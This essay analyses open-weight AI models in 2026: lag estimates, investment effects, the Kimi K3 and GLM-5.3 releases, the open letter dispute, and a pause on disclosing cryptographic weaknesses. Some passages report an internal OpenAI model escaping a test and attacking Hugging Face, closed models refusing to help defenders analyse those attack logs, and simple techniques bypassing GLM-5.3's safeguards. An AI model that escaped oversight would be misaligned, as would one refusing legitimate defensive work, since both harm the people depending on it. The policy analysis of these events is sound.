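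Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She thought that if a discovery threatens systems in use, the people who run them need time to fix them before the details come out. But she distinguished delaying disclosure from slowing down discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and a pause stops them from trying. She also argued that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on which products people buy.

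Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her last point. If two laboratories can do so within months of each other, a third probably can too. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

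The best argument for a pause is that a rival could steal a dangerous result from an American laboratory sooner than it could discover the result itself. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would do this. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if adversaries will find the weaknesses by themselves, and the officials' is strongest if the companies' security is poor. Outsiders cannot easily judge either condition, because the findings and most of the security arrangements are secret.

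Both sides agree on replacing the old encryption quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Each system that changes over reduces the harm that publication could do, so the case for secrecy about these weaknesses should get weaker with time.

Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend. The government could keep the mathematics secret and still publish what it asked the companies to do, under what authority and for how long. VandeHei broadly favoured the NSA's approach but compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". The public learned of the pause from anonymous sources and had no official account to check their claims against.

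## Open-weight models from LLaMA to Kimi K3: progress, catching up and investment

While the leading American laboratories were publishing less, other companies began to give away trained models. People who argue about how this affects progress often treat three separate effects as one: follow-on work that uses the weights, catching up by laboratories behind the frontier, and possibly less investment in the next frontier model.

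### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It shared the code but gave the weights only to researchers and officials who applied for them. Somebody leaked the weights a week later. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that Meta at first tried to remove the copies but in July let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with their own open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI later released some alongside their closed ones.

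DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026, and promised to release its weights on July 27. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model ranked third on a widely used index of capabilities, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both at coding website interfaces and cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers within days, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports.

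According to The Next Web, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Moonshot released the weights of an improved model, K3.1 Pro, on November 4. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the strongest American open-weight model in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

### What others built on the weights

Researchers used LLaMA widely. *Position* (2025), which argues that the law should require frontier laboratories to release small versions of their models, counts about 15,800 citations of the LLaMA paper, more than for any other AI paper of 2023. Outsiders made more than ten modified versions that each passed a million downloads. More than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies used models derived from LLaMA, and closed frontier models later incorporated several of the resulting tools.

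These counts measure use, but not how much of the research would have happened anyway, perhaps with Falcon, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates released in May 2023. Records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, show that language-model researchers did more research-related work after LLaMA's release. But OpenAI launched GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and interest in language models was growing everywhere, so it is hard to say how much of the increase LLaMA caused.

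Some research is impossible without access to a model's weights, the numbers inside it. A researcher needs them to trace how the model arrives at an answer, but a closed developer's service returns only the answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and compared them with more than 130 that used closed models.

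Follow-on work has also contributed to models near the frontier, though the best-documented case involves published papers more than published weights. In a standard transformer, the attention component compares every piece of a text with the others, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. In late 2024 researchers published Gated Delta Networks, a design that needs less computation and builds on earlier, largely academic work. Moonshot developed a related design, described it in a paper and then built it into K3. Lambert also finds related designs in recent models from Alibaba, Nvidia and Ai2. Moonshot says that this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. The idea went from publication to a model near the frontier in under two years, and Moonshot could have used it even if nobody had released any weights.

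Developers still withhold their data methods, which Patel and Han's experiments suggest would help others most. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which strongly favours openness, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe.

### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in steps, and published charts in which accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

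DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview 130 days later. DeepSeek's researchers caught up with little more from OpenAI than the knowledge that the approach worked, which Bostrom had pointed out can be valuable in itself. The 130 days therefore measure how long OpenAI's secret lasted rather than what openness achieved.

DeepSeek's openness mattered for what came next. Its paper on R1 explained the method, which is simple enough to describe here. The model writes a group of answers to a question with a known solution, such as a mathematics problem, and a program marks them. If the $i$th answer earns a reward $r_i$, training makes that answer more or less likely according to

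$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Say two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

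The method needs no worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek reported that a version of the model trained without them learned to check and correct its own reasoning. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced this behaviour in a small model playing an arithmetic game, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, started a public project to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, that ordinary researchers could run.

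This gain from openness went mostly to people well behind the frontier. Lambert notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model sooner than many American companies, so some of those companies probably learned from the paper too. How much they learned is unknown, because closed laboratories rarely disclose what they take from others.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This definition is generous to open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older one in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of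 the data. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Other estimates use different tests. Raschka takes each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a closed model first reached that score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a threshold, such as 45% on a test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated the lag of DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only computer security.

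| Estimate | Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Combined index | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Combined index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models | Combined index | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Best open models | Public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Best open models | Private questions | 8 to 10 months |
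| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine tests, two of them held out | 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

Open models lag behind closed ones by nearly twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones. This is probably because developers of open models train on the public questions, or on very similar ones, which inflates their models' scores. But scores on private tests can also be skewed. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to one of these tests, FrontierMath, which may have inflated closed models' scores. Still, the private tests are probably more accurate, and the LessWrong analysis suggests that the gap on real work is even larger.

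The lag on release day also understates the lag users experience, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in the meantime, the lag rose from 95 days to about 195, averaging about 145, before K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64.

The gap between open and closed models also varies a lot by skill. K3 was among the best models in the world at building websites. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on 41 known flaws in a web browser's software and found a wide gap. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

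It is also unclear whether open models are catching up. Mozilla compared the length of task that models complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models were 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ times as long. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

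That forecast is doubtful. A follower can improve faster than the leader while it uses methods that others have already shown to work, but once it catches up, it has to make its own discoveries. The LessWrong analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

All these figures compare publicly available models. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true frontier is further ahead.

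A short lag also doesn't prove that laboratories catch up because of openness. Moonshot had already finished training K3 when it released the weights, so the release helped other people. Moonshot benefited from earlier papers, but Lambert also credits the company's skill and the fact that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. He thinks that training on the answers of closed American models (distillation) contributed relatively little. When K3 came out, he ranked it above the best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, companies that could read the same papers and had far more money.

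### Whether open weights reduce investment

Dean Ball, who helped design the Trump administration's AI strategy and now works at OpenAI, wrote shortly after K3's launch that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. In Chizhik's summary of the argument (*The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, 2026), open models speed up adoption but weaken the incentive to pay for the next expensive training run.

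Lambert, who has spent years building open models, agrees with the economic argument. A strong open model forces closed laboratories to charge less, which leaves them less profit to reinvest. Investors also expect lower long-run profits, so the laboratories find it harder to raise money. He doubts that these effects will keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He would welcome somewhat slower progress at the frontier because it would give people longer to prepare.

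An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer's profit depends on the length of the lag. Suppose a model costs $12 billion to train and is obsolete after eight months. After running costs, it earns $3 billion a month until an open model matches it and $1 billion a month from then on. If the open model arrives after four months, the developer earns $16 billion, a profit of $4 billion. If it arrives after two months, the developer breaks even, and if it arrives after one month, the developer loses $2 billion.

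Another closed laboratory can threaten that lead as easily as an open one. In a June 2026 essay excerpted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that after a short period at the frontier "competition emerges, and margins compress". If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI after two months, an open model that arrives after four months takes away less than the example implies.

The best evidence on how much income open models take comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, a service through which software developers buy access to models from many companies. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on average, even though they cost six times as much as open ones and scored only about 10% better on benchmarks. At those prices, closed models received about 96% of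 the money, in line with the paper's own figure of over 95%. In 2025, then, open models took very little of the income that pays for frontier development.

Many customers kept using a closed model when a cheaper open one scored better. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers worldwide about $24.8 billion in 2025. These customers may have had good reasons not to switch, such as distrust of Chinese companies or the cost of changing their software, but Nagle and Yue could not separate these motives. A low price per token can also overstate the savings, because some models use more tokens for the same job. Ball called K3 token-hungry. If an open model costs a sixth as much per token but uses twice as many tokens, it costs a third as much for the job.

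The worldwide figure is also uncertain because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. The data leave out chatbot subscriptions, customised models and anything people run on their own computers. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, which probably makes them more willing than others to try an open one. However, leaving out private computers hides some use of open models.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. The venture capital firm Wing reports in *Kimi* (2026) that American laboratories' share of OpenRouter tokens fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year to July 2026.

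Even that drop overstates the loss of income. If the American models were all closed and the rest all open, and closed models still cost six times as much, the American models' 30% of the tokens would bring in 72% of the money. But open models have become more expensive, and Mozilla puts the price of the best one at 60% of the closed leader's. At that ratio, the American share of the money would be about 42%. Some of the rest goes to Moonshot and other open developers, who can also spend it on research, but much of it goes to companies that only host the models.

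### What the growth of computing power shows

Growth in spending on chips and data centres suggests that open weights have not seriously discouraged investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. In October 2026 Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Open models were only months behind the frontier for most of this time, and the release of R1 did not interrupt the growth.

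This shows that open models have not stopped investment. But Ball claims that they slow it, and investment might have grown even faster without them. Sales of computing power grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, but growth slowed before R1 came out, and it is easier to grow quickly from a small base. K3 is a better test because it was closer to the frontier and more useful, but Epoch's figures end at about the time it came out.

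A shortage of computing power may also be protecting the closed laboratories for now. Epoch finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Releasing a model's weights doesn't add computing capacity, and Moonshot had to turn subscribers away for lack of it. While customers compete for scarce capacity, a closed laboratory can keep its prices up even when an open model is nearly as good. Ball's argument should get stronger if supply catches up.

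One reply to Ball is that a shared base saves money. If ten companies each need a model for their own industry and training one costs $100 million, training all ten from scratch costs $1 billion. If one company shares its weights and each of the ten can adapt them for $5 million, the total falls to $150 million. The companies can spend the $850 million they save on something new.

Open weights do save money, but mostly for companies that would never have trained a frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still train their own flagship models, and there is no sign in the growth of computing power that shared weights have let them spend less. Lambert observes that Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones despite raising far less money. This shows that catching up is cheap, which supports Ball at least as much as his critics, because a leader has less reason to spend heavily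 if others can follow for a fraction of the price.

Another reply is that competition makes leaders work harder. Tunguz (2026), an investor, points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models and that Moonshot introduced a new form of attention. Lower costs benefit users, but they don't make models more capable. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, so it might have cut its costs even without pressure from open-weight models.

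Björkegren used the bond market to gauge investors' opinions. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer in future, because they have less reason to save, or when they fear there will be no future to save for. Björkegren measured how interest rates on long-term US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before a model's release to 15 days after it, for 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one.

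Interest rates rose around open releases, which could mean that investors expected faster growth as AI spread through the economy. If they had expected open models to slow growth, rates should have fallen. But there are other possible explanations. For example, businesses may borrow to buy their own hardware when a good open model appears, and more borrowing also pushes rates up. Shares in American technology companies close to AI may have done worse around open releases, as Ball would predict, but those results are too noisy to rely on.

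A more basic weakness of the method is that, with so many releases in under three years, a typical trading day falls inside the window of about two of them, and any other news from the same days gets mixed in. Björkegren adjusts for the overlap by assuming that the effects add up. In some versions of the analysis, the rise around open releases is hard to tell apart from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases holds up better, and it appears whether or not the open model is Chinese.

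### Faster spread and the choice to release

There is much stronger evidence that open models spread existing abilities than that they advance the frontier. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A frontier laboratory has little reason to build such a tool, and the farmers don't need the most capable model.

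Measuring what this adds to an economy is harder. The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, found that countries with more open-source AI activity had faster economic growth. It measured this activity by contributions to GitHub and covered 33 countries, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. But a country with a thriving technology industry is likely to have both more programmers on GitHub and faster growth, even if neither causes the other. The paper also did not cover risks. G7 digital ministers cited it in May 2026 when they said that open-weight models could raise GDP, although they added that the risks needed more work.

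Developers also choose which models to release, and this affects every comparison between open and closed ones. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer with a general model and a specialist who could adapt it. The developer picks a level of openness $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The specialist then improves the model's performance by

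$$\frac{\omega\,[1-\delta(1-\omega)-c\,\omega]}{2},$$

where $\delta$ sets the developer's share of the revenue and $c$ is the cost of running the model. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the improvement is 0.027 for a nearly closed model ($\omega = 0.1$) and 0.45 for a fully open one. Here openness has a large reuse effect.

The developer may still keep its model closed if the model already earns a lot without the specialist's help. *Open Sourcing GPTs* reached a similar conclusion about firms with a large lead. Part of the gap between open and closed models therefore exists because developers keep their best models closed. Google, for example, sells access to Gemini and gives away the smaller Gemma.

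Qiu and colleagues use the game-theoretic model to study rules like the EU's exemption for open-source models. They find that the quality of the AI model determines whether a larger penalty for staying closed or a different definition of "open" influences the developer more. But they assume that the developer has already paid for the general model before the game starts, so their results don't show whether such a rule would discourage anyone from training the next one, which is what Ball and his critics disagree about.

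K3 does not fit the pattern of releasing only weaker models. Lambert explains that Chinese laboratories first turned to open weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from customers in California. A company short of computing power can also reach more people if others run its model. Days after K3's launch, Alibaba said it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Until then it had sold access to its largest models without releasing their weights. Once a rival has given away a model nearly as good, a company loses much less by doing the same. Qiu and colleagues leave out this kind of pressure because they model only one developer.

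## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and cannot take them back, although it could switch off its own K3 service at any time. American officials had already been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and the release turned their discussions into a public dispute between Anthropic and much of the rest of the industry.

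### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen weak safeguards or withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Anyone can then run a copy on a private computer, where nobody else can monitor it. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo this training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

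The same loss of control protects users, who can inspect the model, keep their data on their own machines, and continue using a version they depend on. The Information reports that some developers built products on Anthropic's Fable 5, which was withdrawn shortly after its release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on June 12. Anthropic restored the model on July 1. A similar withdrawal would not have interrupted a company running open weights on its own hardware.

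A break-in at Hugging Face became the favourite example of open-weight supporters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face's security team asked closed models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused, apparently because the evidence looked like an attack. The team completed the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacker turned out to be mainly an internal OpenAI model, which had escaped from a test with reduced safeguards.

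The incident shows that closed models can cause serious harm and that their safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, since a closed developer could also have solved the second problem by giving verified emergency responders a less restricted service.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly training K3 on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot denied it. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that officials had repeatedly proposed restricting Chinese open models, but that colleagues who feared harming innovation had blocked every proposal.

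Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against such restrictions. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 signatory organisations, up from the 77 that Fierce Network initially counted. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. Nathan Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, also signed, so he is a party to this dispute as well as an analyst of it.

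Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices, and keep them from being locked into one supplier. They admit that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to fund computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

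Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

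Amodei accepted much of the economic argument, but he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Biology was his most worrying case, since preparing a defence against a new disease can take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Neither side asked for a general ban, but they may still disagree more than this suggests, because a mandatory test has little effect unless a model can fail it. A closed developer whose model fails could add monitoring and release it anyway. An open developer has fewer remedies and might have to keep the weights private. A rule that sets the same requirements for open and closed models could therefore stop more open releases than closed ones.

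In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, written the day after Amodei's reply, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026) complained that everyone involved seemed to keep the debate shallow on purpose. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and strong open models push down its prices. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Many smaller signatories build products on open weights and want them to stay cheap.

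Google's and OpenAI's positions are harder to interpret, because both companies signed the letter even though they depend on closed models. That might make their support more credible, but the letter did not commit them to releasing anything. By August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was publicly warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

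Commey explains why neither group's preference is a reliable guide to what is good for society. A closed developer may restrict access too much because it keeps its subscription income whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, while a company that profits when its model becomes a standard may release too much because the harm strangers do with it falls on others. Another argument for openness, that it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, depends less on anyone's sales. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest case for open models, according to Newsroom America (2026).

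### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

The argument became more concrete in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored lower than both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

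Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tried the model. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

On September 29 Anthropic's researchers published their own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. They found that both models could build complete attacks on software without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They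 concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed about equally well. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, chance could easily explain the difference.

The comparison of safeguards is less informative about Z.ai in particular. Anthropic screens requests to Claude with separate systems on its own servers. Z.ai had also announced systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it cannot make people who download the weights use those systems. Much of the difference therefore comes from releasing the weights, and even a more careful open developer would have trouble eliminating it.

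Lambert replied on October 6 that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but it is hard to interpret because an attacker who uses a private copy leaves no record with the developer, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

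Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. But successful defence also produces disclosures, and defenders using Mythos Preview had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by themselves. Blaming open weights for the October disclosures would require knowing who found the flaws, which models they used, and whether attackers had exploited the flaws first.

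### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models were now so good that withholding closed ones made little difference. Whether he is right depends on who can get a substitute. A government agency might steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, or use a foreign model, but volunteers who maintain free software might have none of these options.

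Commey turns this into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries look for substitutes when a developer withholds its model, and so do defenders. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for something easy to use. Each of the first two groups has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute, at a rate $\lambda$ per year, so the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. The probability that a group still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the model is worth $q$ to the group, releasing it immediately adds an expected

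$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the group can do at that time. Release adds little for a group that would probably have found a substitute anyway.

The table applies the formula at one year after the decision. The first row uses the values from Commey's main example, and the other two use cases from the paper that show how the answer can change.

| Case | Adversaries' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
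|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries are faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the main example, defenders lose slightly more than sophisticated adversaries do when a model is withheld. In the second, the adversaries gain almost four times as much as defenders from a release. The third shows that speed alone doesn't determine which side gains more. These figures also leave out opportunistic attackers, who get nearly the full value of a released model because they have few other ways to obtain one.

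Commey then adds these attackers, the wider benefits of access and the drawback of not being able to recall the weights. In the main example, the best policy is now to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control of access and then release with minimal restrictions. The inputs are assumed rather than measured. Permanent control is best for 7.7% of the input combinations Commey tries within narrow ranges and for 32.3% within wide ones.

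Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders search for substitutes independently, which rules out an event that gives both groups a substitute at once. That assumption fits the events of 2026 badly, because the release of a rival's weights is such an event. If Anthropic withholds a model and Z.ai publishes an equivalent five months later, both groups can download it that day, and the adversaries' advantage lies mainly in whatever they managed to steal or build before then.

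Defenders also need the means to run a model once they have downloaded it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3, which a small hospital won't have. When Commey allows for delays in putting a model to use, immediate release with safeguards beats the defenders-first policy only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. The signatories of the open letter are therefore relying on defenders having the staff and hardware to act quickly, as well as access to the model.

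### Does openness rule out a pause?

Bostrom claimed that openness about science and code makes the race between developers closer, so that no developer can pause for safety work without falling behind. Commey studies what happens after a developer has finished a model, so the paper does not test this claim directly. But its formula can help test the claim if rival laboratories replace the adversaries in it.

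Suppose a developer with a finished model wants to pause for $s$ years, and $n$ rivals are each working independently on an equivalent, with the same rate $\lambda$. If the developer keeps everything secret, the chance that it is still alone after the pause is

$$e^{-n\lambda s}.$$

If a rival takes four months on average, a six-month pause preserves the lead only 22% of the time against one rival and 1% of the time against three. If a rival takes two years on average, the chances are 78% and 47%. Publishing the weights on the first day reduces all of these to zero. Openness thus destroys a valuable lead when rivals are slow, and very little when they are fast. (The formula exaggerates the risk in the first weeks, because nobody can copy a frontier model overnight.)

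The evidence from AI so far looks more like the fast case. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-preview in 130 days without access to its weights or training method, and others rebuilt AlphaFold 3 in about six months from a published description. Competition at the frontier is close mainly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all doing similar work with huge resources, and none of them needs another's weights. Open models bring in many new users, but a company still needs a very large number of chips to train the next frontier model. Bostrom's claim holds better for laboratories further behind the frontier, which can start from K3 instead of from nothing.

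Bostrom also argued that a developer with a lead could use it to be careful. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, which gave selected defenders a head start of more than four months, from April until the release of GLM-5.3's weights in about late August. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in computer security, and describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If open developers catch up sooner, defenders have less time, as Bostrom predicted.

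However, Anthropic delayed only the general release of a model and kept developing new ones. Nobody has yet shown that a lead makes a laboratory stop research, though some of its staff might want it to. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who later proposed limits on pretraining loss.

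In June the US government took two of Anthropic's models out of use with a single order. It could not have done the same to K3, because K3's weights are published. Once a model's weights are published, a government can't pause its use, but this doesn't prevent the government from pausing the training of the next model, because training depends on large data centres and on chips that governments can control. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow down future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

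### The law in Europe, China and the United States

The European Union's AI Act gives open models lighter duties but still regulates the most powerful ones. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence need not prepare the technical documentation the Act requires from developers of other general-purpose models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. K3 may not qualify for this exemption, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement.

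The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token of text. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations and exceed the threshold. Its developer would have to test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights were public. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code for carrying out these duties puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release because open weights are hard to monitor.

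China regulates public chatbots at home while promoting open models abroad. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass security assessments and register their algorithms, but these rules give the government no power over copies of models in other countries. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would not cover offering access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

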